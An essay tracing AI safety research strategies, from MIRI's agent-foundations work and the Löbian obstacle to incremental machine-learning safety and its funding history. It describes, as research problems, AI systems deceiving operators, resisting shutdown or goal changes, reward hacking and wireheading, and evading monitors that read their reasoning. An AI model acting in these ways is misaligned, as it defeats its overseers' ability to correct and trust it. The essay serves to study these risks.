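# Pursuing the Safety of Superintelligence Directly or Through Incremental AI Safety Research

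## Two research strategies and the organisations that pursue them

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all domains. Nobody has built one, though several companies are trying. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, said in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast that he expected one in roughly two to three years. He also said it might take ten or twenty.

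AI safety research aims to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Researchers disagree about how to prepare for superintelligence. Some take a direct approach, choosing research problems based on what it would take to make a superintelligent system safe, even if nobody can test such a system yet. Others take an incremental approach, making existing systems safer and applying the methods to more capable systems as they are developed.

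OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* states the incremental position plainly. OpenAI once expected a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones. It now expects a long series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It therefore practises iterative deployment, releasing successively stronger systems and correcting the faults that use reveals. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) makes the underlying assumption explicit. It calls this assumption "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability will not leap while computing power and research effort grow gradually, though progress could still be very fast in calendar time. If that holds, Google DeepMind can plan for the next several increases in scale and leave the novel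 risks of superintelligence to future work.

Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving and others founded in 2026, takes the direct approach. Its founders want grounds for confidence that a superintelligence will be safe before anyone trains one. They describe most of the methods companies use as "essentially reactive", meaning that they work but give little insight into when they will stop working.

The word "alignment" also causes confusion. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find three ideals behind it: an AI system that reliably does its task, one that does not worsen social ills, and one that does not pursue goals that would lead it to take control from people. These ideals can conflict. For example, a method that stops a model from inventing facts makes it more reliable but also more competent, which a researcher who fears a takeover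 may not welcome without other precautions. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in work on very advanced future systems, and later researchers extended it to chatbots. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, a 2026 forum essay, objects to this broader use and argues that good news about products has given much of the field a false sense of security.

"Direct" also has two meanings. It can refer to the research strategy above or to a commercial plan, called a straight shot, to release no product before a safe superintelligence, as at Safe Superintelligence Inc. An organisation can pursue either without the other. Resolution does direct research but plans no large training runs, so it is not trying to build a superintelligence. OpenAI sells products, but for a time it had a Superalignment team that worked on systems smarter than people. A straight-shot company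 could do all its safety work incrementally, on models it never releases.

The dispute over superintelligence is mostly within AI safety. It is distinct from the better-known dispute between AI safety and AI ethics, which studies bias and other present harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 conference papers and found that about 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics.

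### Approving code that people can check, and code that they cannot

Suppose an AI system writes computer code, and a person must approve the code before a company runs it.

An incremental researcher works on code that people can still check. The researcher might plant known bugs in a program, give some reviewers an AI assistant, and count the bugs that each group catches. The results can be discouraging. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a study of AI review tools, cites a controlled experiment in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, saved no time and felt no more confident. But because the experimenters could see that the tool had fallen short, somebody can now change it and run the test again, and the incremental approach depends on repeating this process.

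Others would remove the human reviewer. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review cannot keep up with the volume of AI-written code, and that AI agents already review it at least as well. That may be right for ordinary software, where tests and crashes expose many of the mistakes that reviewers miss. But the argument leaves open why anyone should trust the reviewing agent.

The direct researcher starts from that question and considers the worst case, in which code too complex for any person to check comes from a system that might have reasons to hide a flaw. Planted bugs are of limited help here, because people can only plant bugs they can think of. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, written at the AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give two reasons to expect trouble even from a system with no hidden aims. The first is that if developers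 train a system to win human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. The second is that an AI system's errors may not look like a person's. They imagine an agent that writes a test for covert disloyalty and names the file scheming_test.py, which tips off the model being tested, and few reviewers would think to check for that.

One possible basis for trust is a mathematical result about the training procedure. Resolution hopes to prove that, given enough training time and data, the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerably low level. It calls such results asymptotic guarantees. It might be possible to prove one for debate, a procedure in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Theorists have proved guarantees of this type for some simpler learning algorithms, but not for the neural networks behind current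 AI, and Resolution's founders do not expect to prove them for neural networks. They would settle for proofs under stated assumptions, plus experiments that bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible.

Another candidate is to inspect the system's internal workings instead of its output. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that a more capable model can pretend more convincingly in a test, but that it is less clear whether the model can get better at not thinking about the pretence.

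Formal verification, in which a computer proves that code meets a written specification, would interest both kinds of researcher. Someone would still have to judge whether the specification describes the right behaviour.

The split between direct and incremental research only partly matches the split between theory and experiment, because some direct researchers experiment on existing systems. Hubinger, for example, wants far more work on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can practise finding and removing it. He chose this work because of what smarter systems will require.

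The boundary between work that people can check and work they cannot is also moving. In November 2025 Hubinger judged that people could still understand what models did by reading the record of it. By September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist was reporting in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that the company's main monitoring method, reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, was becoming less dependable with each advance.

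### Four meanings of "harder"

Direct researchers often call the superintelligence problem the harder one. They may mean any of four things, and the evidence for each is different.

People who say that aligning superintelligence is harder may mean that a working method is technically difficult to find. Hubinger thinks the root cause is the loss of ground truth. Once people can no longer check a system's work, they have no reliable way to tell good work from bad, so they cannot find faults and fix them as they do now. Nobody knows how much harder this makes alignment. Hubinger borrows a scale of difficulty from his colleague Chris Olah that runs from building a steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to solving P versus NP, a famous open problem in mathematics. If the only task were to train away faults that people can easily detect, alignment would be at the steam-engine end and the incremental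 approach would probably be enough. He thinks the Apollo level is still very possible, because current models have produced little evidence either way.

A problem can also be harder to test. Irving complained to Reed that none of the companies' data comes from a superintelligence, and he expects behaviour to shift once models pass human level. He had seen a smaller shift at DeepMind around 2022, when his team trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist, and then trained it on poetry too. Its factual answers stayed free of racism, but it readily wrote horrible racist poems. Bowkis and colleagues add that nobody can safely put a powerful system where it could do serious damage just to see what happens. Researchers have to use indirect measures, such as honesty tests, and judge how informative they are.

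A problem's tolerance for error is separate from its technical difficulty. Proving a theorem can be very difficult, but a wrong proof usually wastes little more than time. Similarly, a developer whose experiment produces a weak model notices and tries again. A serious enough alignment failure might leave no second attempt, because a mistaken safety assessment could put a dangerous system into use before anyone found the mistake.

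Finally, the work can be harder to fund or staff. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* lists the reasons experimental work is easier to support: companies already employ people who run machine-learning experiments, the results improve products, and funders can see whether an experiment worked. Its author guesses that only tens of people worldwide work on the central questions of superintelligence. This difficulty can change quickly because it depends on funders' decisions. Resolution, for example, went from a first conversation to a $160 million grant in six weeks. Its founders still expect to compete with other groups for a small number of experienced researchers.

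A harder problem can still deserve to come first, because priority depends on how much extra effort would change the outcome and how much the outcome matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten more researchers could raise either the chance of fixing some product fault from 90 to 91 per cent or the chance of aligning a superintelligence from 5 to 7 per cent. The second problem is much harder, but the researchers would improve the chance of solving it by twice as much. The stakes would also be higher. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. Companies also have commercial reasons to fix the product fault anyway.

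The argument fails if the second figure does not change. Nobody knows the real numbers, and Resolution's founders admit they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed. Incremental researchers can also reply that working on present systems is the best way to tackle the later problem, perhaps because those systems will soon do much of the alignment research themselves. Hubinger calls that "a very good plan" but still wants people working on the hard parts now, partly because researchers who have never tried them cannot tell whether an AI system is doing them well. OpenAI concedes that using greater intelligence to align superintelligence is "not yet proven". MIRI replies in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that OpenAI should take responsibility for proving it.

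### Four kinds of organisation and five channels of influence

Safety researchers work at universities, nonprofits, government institutes and companies that build AI systems. An employer's funding sources can shape their work, as can its control over access to models and computing power, publication, career rewards and dismissal.

A company pays for safety research out of sales and investment. Nonprofits rely mostly on grants, whose terms vary. Resolution began with a single funder, the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, which made $52 million of the $160 million conditional on successful hiring and on computing needs. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the nonprofit FAR.AI drew its 2025 commitments from several sources, including the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Charitable funding may soon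 become even more closely tied to AI companies, since Resolution's founders expect a great deal of it to come from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's stock-market listing.

Researchers inside AI companies have better access to models. Resolution's founders accept that joining a company would have solved their problems with model access and security, and they expect companies to withhold their newest models from outsiders who cannot keep them secure. They stayed independent partly so that they could speak freely. "We might need to yell," they write, if they find only evidence that alignment is difficult. By default, they publish openly and quickly after checking for dangerous uses. However, a nonprofit that needs a company's models may hesitate to criticise that company publicly.

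Researchers' incentives depend on where they work. Resolution pays more than most nonprofits and universities but cannot match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff, which tie a researcher's wealth to the employer's success. University researchers need papers, and experiments produce them more reliably than theory does. Tenure makes a professor hard to dismiss, but it does not cover the students and junior staff who do much of the work. In a company, the managers who can dismiss a safety researcher may also be responsible for the product the researcher criticises. Government researchers depend on ministers' priorities, but they get governments' attention. Irving told Reed that other governments gave more attention to outside research when his institute presented it alongside its own.

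These observations suggest five hypotheses, each of which could turn out to be wrong.

| Channel | Hypothesis | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Organisations that live on product sales favour safety problems that their products already have. | Such companies give superintelligence research large budgets that last. |
| Access to models and computing power | Outsiders choose theory and small experiments because they lack the newest models. | Outsiders who gain full access keep doing the same work. |
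| Freedom to publish | Company researchers publish fewer findings that embarrass their employer. | Companies publish unfavourable results as often and as promptly as outsiders do. |
| Career rewards | Researchers drift towards work that soon brings papers, promotion or valuable shares. | Many stay on slow problems that bring none of these. |
| Power to dismiss | Researchers criticise an organisation less when its managers can dismiss them. | Employees criticise their own company as openly as outsiders do, and keep their jobs. |

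A difference between organisations would not by itself show that the organisations caused it, because researchers also choose employers who share their views. Irving, for example, told Reed that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, were already sketching their disagreement on blackboards in 2018 or 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. Amodei thought that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew, but Irving doubted that this would hold once the model surpassed human ability.

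## A nonprofit works on superintelligence before it exists, 2000 to 2024

MIRI was working on superintelligence years before most AI researchers took the subject seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In its *Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) recalls that it first wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because it assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong once he looked into what he called the Friendly AI problem, an early name for alignment. MIRI dates its change of focus to around 2003.

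The change was gradual. Yudkowsky's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, an early announcement that invited donations, already listed Friendly AI among the Institute's subjects. It also gave the Institute's long-term purpose as directly implementing the Singularity, the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence. So for some years the same small group hoped both to build a superintelligence and to make it safe. One early project was Flare, a programming language meant to suit an AI that improves itself. The Institute dropped it as its focus shifted to Friendly AI, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a reposted Wikipedia article. The Institute's early money came from futurists and from transhumanists, who hope to extend human abilities through technology.

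From about 2006 to 2012 the Institute mainly built an audience. It co-hosted a conference called the Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on clear thinking. It made technical research its main work only in 2013, when it took its present name.

### Why MIRI started with theory

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that superintelligent systems could be catastrophic. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) drew on the book throughout and listed research problems for MIRI.

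Their argument starts from the claim that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A superintelligent system would therefore have reasons, by default, to take what people use, deceive its operators and resist changes to its goals. Even if the system understood what its designers had meant, that would not make it do what they wanted. People still use contraception after learning that natural selection made sex pleasant because it leads to reproduction. Designers also could not write out their intentions in full because, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2011, intentions are vague and depend on context. A system with the goal of curing cancer might kidnap test subjects because nobody had thought to rule that out.

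Soares and Fallenstein explained their preference for theory with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because the position on the board does not dictate the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves. No computer can finish that search, but programmers can use the idea to understand what their practical shortcuts are approximating. Soares and Fallenstein thought that general intelligence had no such description, and that engineers might build a superintelligence without one. They did not trust testing to make up for the missing theory. They cited a search program that was supposed to design an oscillator but instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

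The nonprofit's researchers left out problems that ordinary AI research would probably solve or that people could later hand to AI systems. They expected machines to do much of the research on the way to superintelligence. But they saw no safe way to ask a system to remove its own reasons for deceiving its programmers. They also admitted that work begun so early might prove irrelevant.

MIRI's choice to work on theory is some evidence against the hypothesis that outsiders choose theory because they lack access to the newest models. In 2014 no company had a general-purpose model to share, and MIRI would have wanted the theory even if one had.

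The resulting field, agent foundations, is mathematical research on how an ideal reasoning agent would decide, reason about itself and accept correction. One problem is how to design an agent that switches off when somebody presses its shutdown button, but has no incentive to press the button itself or to stop anyone else from pressing it. A penalty for resisting would reward the agent for finding forms of resistance that the penalty did not cover. Soares and Fallenstein thought the best proposal they had was only a partial solution.

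### Why an agent cannot vouch for its successor

People may create a superintelligence indirectly, by building a less capable system that improves itself or designs a successor. The outcome would then depend on how well the original system reasons about something smarter than itself. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a longer treatment of this problem by the same two researchers.

Suppose an agent acts only after proving, in some formal system T, that the action will serve its goal. It considers building a smarter successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. The agent cannot predict everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. Instead, it has to reason generally that the successor acts only on what T proves, that whatever T proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore serve the goal.

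The problem is the claim that whatever T proves is true. The agent needs T to prove □P → P, where □P means "T proves P", for every statement P of the form "this action serves the goal". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove □P → P only if T already proves P itself. The agent can therefore vouch for the successor only on actions it could have approved without the successor's help. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

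The proof is short. It needs a sentence that refers to its own provability, along with three conditions that *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies as the source of the trouble:

- Necessitation: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- Axiom K: □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- Axiom 4: □A → □□A.

Now assume that T proves □P → P for some statement P.

1. Construct a sentence S that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves S, then P". In symbols, S ↔ (□S → P). Gödel's methods make this possible.
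2. T proves S → (□S → P). By necessitation and axiom K, T also proves □S → (□□S → □P).
3. Axiom 4 supplies □S → □□S, so T proves □S → □P.
4. Combining that with the assumption □P → P, T proves □S → P.
5. But □S → P is equivalent to S. So T proves S and, by necessitation, □S.
6. From □S and □S → P, T proves P.

If P is a contradiction, the same steps show that a system that can prove its own consistency must be inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

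An agent can avoid the obstacle by using a stronger system, such as T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true. It can then trust a successor that uses plain T. But that successor can only trust something weaker than T, so each generation uses a weaker system than its parent, which is a poor basis for self-improvement. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes another solution, in which the agent forbids the successor to act and uses it only to prove theorems. The agent then doesn't need to trust the successor's decisions, but it loses most of the reason for building one.

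Real AI systems act on probabilities rather than formal proofs, but Soares and Fallenstein argued that many of the same obstacles reappear in early logics that use probabilities, and that toy models had already produced partial solutions. Four years later Soares reported solving the original version of the problem and said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually." His announcement gave no proof that outsiders could check, and MIRI still described the paper as forthcoming in its fundraising post that year.

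Others have continued the work. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once sentences can refer to themselves, and offers two replacements that avoid this. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski sketches results about which properties of an agent that maximises expected utility will persist as it modifies itself. All of this work concerns idealised agents, whereas a neural network does not choose its actions by searching for proofs in a fixed system. The general question of how one agent can have well-founded confidence in a smarter one is still open.

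### Karnofsky advises donors to hold back

People repeatedly asked GiveWell, a charity evaluator, whether the Institute deserved support. GiveWell (2010) published the view of its co-founder Holden Karnofsky that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but that the Institute was not a strong place to give. A year later he discussed this with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who valued the Institute's work. In their exchange, which GiveWell (2011) posted, Tallinn granted that it was hard to value early safety tools without knowing when anyone would need them, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

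In 2012 Karnofsky set out his full case on the forum LessWrong. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent even if the Institute designed a superintelligence with a goal it believed to be safe and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that a proof of safety can rest on the wrong definition of safety, as has often happened in cryptography. This objection remains strong, and it applies just as much to the guarantees that Resolution now hopes to prove.

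Karnofsky's alternative was "tool AI". Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it does not drive the car. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work this way by default, and thought such a tool might help so much with the safety problem that earlier theory would be useless. This was an early form of the plan to have AI systems do alignment research. Yudkowsky had already argued that a system would need goals to direct its own thinking before it could find superintelligent answers, but Karnofsky found this argument vague. In a more practical reply under Karnofsky's post, a systems administrator described routinely letting programs act with as little human input as possible once they answered a question reliably. AI companies have since moved from chatbots to agents in much the same way.

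Karnofsky also thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to seem meaningless or unimportant, partly because weaker AI tools would transform the world first. That prediction looks wrong so far, because the leading AI companies all work on the same distinction under the name of alignment.

His complaints about the organisation were harder to dispute. The Institute had few measurable goals and few impressive endorsements. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Karnofsky advised donors who cared about the cause to set their money aside for other groups, partly to give the Institute a reason to improve. Luke Muehlhauser, its new executive director, read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had never answered in clear writing. He pointed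 to reforms under way, including having three or four people regularly check the bank accounts. He also recalled that when he phoned the Institute's advisers after his appointment, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

### Open Philanthropy reviews five results

By 2016 Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He and two colleagues had to decide how much to give MIRI, and Open Philanthropy published an unusually frank account of how they decided.

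Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results in agent foundations. Four technical advisers took part: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result was unpublished and confidential, so only Christiano and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, reviewed it, after MIRI presented it to them. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the whole group then met for a day.

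The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Taken together, it was comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on self-reference in a theorem-proving program, which its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has since become the main route to more capable AI, which makes their judgement more important now.

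Before the review, MIRI predicted that readers would probably be unimpressed without much more time for discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. That may have been true, but it meant that a poor verdict could hardly count against the research, and Open Philanthropy said it saw no compelling alternative way to assess progress. The panel also had leanings. Open Philanthropy suspected that safety research worked best close to cutting-edge machine learning, where MIRI had very little experience. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most favourable of the advisers.

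Open Philanthropy felt that it could justify anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and settled on $500,000. It wanted to credit MIRI for describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, to sustain an unusual line of research, and to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. But it worried that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had put mainstream researchers off the subject. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest so far.

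The next grant came sooner than planned and was much bigger. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, Open Philanthropy awarded $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was that one widely respected machine-learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's theory of logical induction very positively. This theory, the result MIRI had been keeping confidential in 2016, shows how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or disproving them. On balance, the advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now thought the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

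### Research in private

In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to new research that relied more on engineering. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, described the aim as "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused him at ten but no longer did by twenty, because mathematicians had worked out better concepts and passed them on. He thought nobody yet had concepts good enough to state the alignment problem precisely.

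The new team wrote software to test its ideas. It hoped to replace gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments, with a method that would be transparent from the start. Soares thought even major progress in making existing kinds of AI more robust would leave them too opaque to align. Incremental researchers, by contrast, were starting to work on those systems.

MIRI also decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares mainly worried that a good theory of alignment might help people build more capable AI. He contrasted probability theory, which became central to the invention of modern machine learning, with interval arithmetic, which calculates upper and lower bounds on an answer. Interval arithmetic makes a computation more reliable but no faster, so publishing it could not do this kind of harm. MIRI could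 not tell in advance which of the two its own discoveries would resemble. Its researchers had also noticed that they avoided ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing.

Soares acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, reduce feedback from other scientists, and give donors less evidence on which to judge it. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial, but thought MIRI could now bear them because money had become less of a constraint. The early hypothesis that companies suppress awkward findings should be applied cautiously here, since a nonprofit with no product to protect also chose secrecy.

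In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan, supporting its remaining research on a smaller scale, and writing up its views. During this period, in 2022, Yudkowsky published his arguments for why alignment would probably fail.

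### From research to policy

MIRI changed its priorities in 2023 and announced the change in January 2024, under a new chief executive, Malo Bourgon. Its top priority was now to persuade governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* explained that the organization had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement.

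Some MIRI staff had found the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected. In an autumn 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median estimate was that AI with general human-level ability would arrive in nine years. The public and politicians had listened to warnings about extinction more readily than MIRI had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares had gone further than most of their colleagues and concluded that people should not attempt alignment until they had found ways to enhance human intelligence.

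Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the long run, and that technical work for safety standards would persuade companies and governments more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public would. One reader objected that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. This objection is reasonable, but it does not settle what MIRI should have done if it was right about how much time remained.

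In its *Communications Strategy*, MIRI (2024) stated explicitly that its objective was for major powers to shut down worldwide development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. It set up a communications team and a Technical Governance Team, which does research to support policy, and continued some alignment research. When Roko, a forum user, asked what MIRI was doing, a member of the communications team replied that its charity status limited its work in Washington. At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) had reserves for about two years but was unsure where later funding would come from.

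### What donors paid for, and what they could not check

Donations kept the Institute going when it was badly run. In the comments on Karnofsky's critique, Yudkowsky wrote that he had lacked the ability to run it and that it survived long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because donors kept giving. Donors also paid for research that had no customers and little prospect of a conventional grant. Without them, MIRI could hardly have spent years on corrigibility or logical induction when so few others were working on superintelligence.

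The same independence left MIRI with few outside checks. It had no product that could fail, and it got little guidance from academic referees. Soares knew of no AI journal or conference that would welcome a paper whose main achievement was to make its authors less confused. The remaining check came from donors, who relied on a few expert opinions, and one favourable review had helped to bring in $3.75 million.

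Secrecy made the work even harder to judge, but donors kept giving. MIRI's fundraiser just after it announced the policy raised $946,981 from 345 donors, according to MIRI (2018), well above its first target of $500,000 but short of the second. Good Ventures, the foundation that financed Open Philanthropy's grants, records a further $2,652,500 over two years. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given more than $14.7 million in all, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That was over three times what it had promised by 2017.

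MIRI eventually judged its own work harshly and changed course without any donor forcing it to. But it had not published the technical details, so outside researchers could not tell which ideas had failed, or whether a larger team or a different approach might have made them work.

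## Safety research turns to existing machine learning, 2016 to 2021

The four researchers who advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's work in 2016 (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano) were also writing a research agenda with John Schulman of OpenAI and Dan Mané of Google. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five problems that people could start testing on existing machine-learning systems. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, called it a landmark paper.

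Its authors cited Bostrom's book on superintelligence but thought that extreme scenarios tended to produce speculative and imprecise discussion. They wrote instead about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. They expected the same problems to matter more as AI systems became more capable and took on more important work, which is the incremental approach in an early form. Their main example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot that could go wrong in five ways:

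- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: it learned its job in a factory, and it uses harsh factory chemicals in an office.

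"Scalable oversight" has since come to refer to a harder problem. In 2016 the main difficulty was the amount of human time needed. A person with a few hours could judge the robot's work well, but could not do so thousands of times during training. Researchers now use the term for methods that help people judge work too difficult for them to check unaided.

Roytburg and Miller credit the paper with turning the philosophical worries of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical agenda. They connect the problem of side effects, for example, to Bostrom's story of an AI that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. But the paper's five problems leave out much of what MIRI considered hardest, such as how a system could have good reason to trust a smarter successor.

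### Reward hacking becomes something to test

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement, trying things out and adjusting their behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. *MIRI's Approach* (MIRI, 2015) describes such a learner with unlimited computing power. It answers questions from a box that scores its answers, and it searches through every possible plan for one that earns a high score. If it can open the box, its best plan is probably to alter the box so that the score is always perfect, which researchers call wireheading. Nobody could build that learner, so for years people studied the problem mainly through theory.

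Amodei and colleagues treated wireheading as one form of a broader fault that already occurred in simple systems. Learning programs had found glitches that let them win video games. An advertising system that shows popular adverts in larger type will make them more popular still, so that an advert with a brief burst of clicks becomes permanently dominant. If designers reward the cleaning robot for using bleach, because it might use more when it cleans more, it can earn the reward by pouring the bottle down the drain. Amodei and colleagues thought these cases had general causes, such as a reward based on only part of what the designer cared about, so researchers could look for general remedies.

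As one remedy for reward hacking, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) proposed planting a tempting flaw in the reward system and stopping the agent if it exploited it. The paper acknowledged that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and misbehave elsewhere. It also proposed an experiment, based on earlier theoretical work, in which researchers would give an ordinary learning program a "delusion box", which lets it distort its own view of the world, and check whether it still did its real task.

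In 2017, DeepMind researchers published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small tests in which an agent moves around a grid. The agent trains on a reward it can see, while a hidden score records whether it did what its designers wanted. Two standard learning programs became good at earning the visible reward but failed the tests in which that reward left out part of the designers' intention. The researchers had expected this because neither program had any way to handle the problem. The experiment mainly gave later researchers a baseline to improve on.

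### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

In a November 2016 essay, Christiano gave a more ambitious reason for working with existing methods. He thought that people might build AI with general human-level ability by running known learning methods on far more computing power, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He called this possibility "prosaic" and put its probability above 10 per cent, which looks cautious now. Prosaic alignment is research on aligning an AI system built in roughly this way.

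He expected such a system to use reinforcement learning, and nobody had a ready method for making it pursue what humans want instead of an easily calculated score. His example was an automated business that maximises its profit. Its shareholders benefit as long as they control its hardware and its reward. But a more capable version could also influence government policy, extort money and manipulate people, and eventually neither the shareholders nor the law could restrain it.

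Christiano saw little reason to wait for the real system before starting alignment work. Building it would settle many engineering details, but he did not expect those details to reveal how to align it. He also argued that starting early could add only a limited amount of work. If four designs are equally likely and each needs a completely different alignment method, researchers who work on all four will do at most four times as much work as researchers who know the right one. In general, knowing the design in advance speeds up the work by at most a factor of one divided by the probability of the most likely design.

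He thought even failure would be useful. If prosaic alignment is impossible, developers will not be able to solve it quickly once they have a dangerous system, so people would need to agree in advance not to build one. Strong evidence that it is impossible might persuade AI researchers to take such an agreement seriously.

Prosaic alignment does not fit neatly into either research strategy. Christiano chose his problem by thinking about systems far more capable than people, as a direct researcher would, but wanted to work on it with existing methods. In a footnote to its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), MIRI described him as a top-tier researcher tackling the core problems directly.

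### MIRI's objection to methods without a theory

MIRI had set out its main objection to trial and error a year before Christiano's essay. It returned to the circuit that was meant to be an oscillator but became a radio. The design depended on a nearby computer, so it would not have worked elsewhere. If the experimenters had tested it on a simulated board without radio signals, they would not have noticed that anything could go wrong. MIRI concluded that testing a superintelligent system would be essential but insufficient, because people would also need to understand why the system was likely to find only acceptable solutions. It added that good behaviour in a highly intelligent system would not always amount to maximising a reward controlled by a much less intelligent supervisor.

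Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical safety, summarised MIRI's reasoning in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. MIRI argues that people without a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason will make many mistakes in designing one, and that even minor mistakes in an advanced system are likely to be catastrophic. A reply from MIRI accepted this as a decent summary. Incremental researchers disagree mainly with the second claim. Engineers in every field make mistakes when they lack a complete theory, but they can usually fix them.

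In 2018 Yudkowsky raised a similar objection to Christiano's plan for going beyond simple human feedback. The plan was to combine many copies of a limited AI system into a more capable overseer, train a better system under that overseer, and repeat the process. Yudkowsky pointed out that it is easy to check whether a program solves a Rubik's cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send mobile-phone signals. Developers can therefore train a program to work by rewarding success, but they have no simple reward for making it safe.

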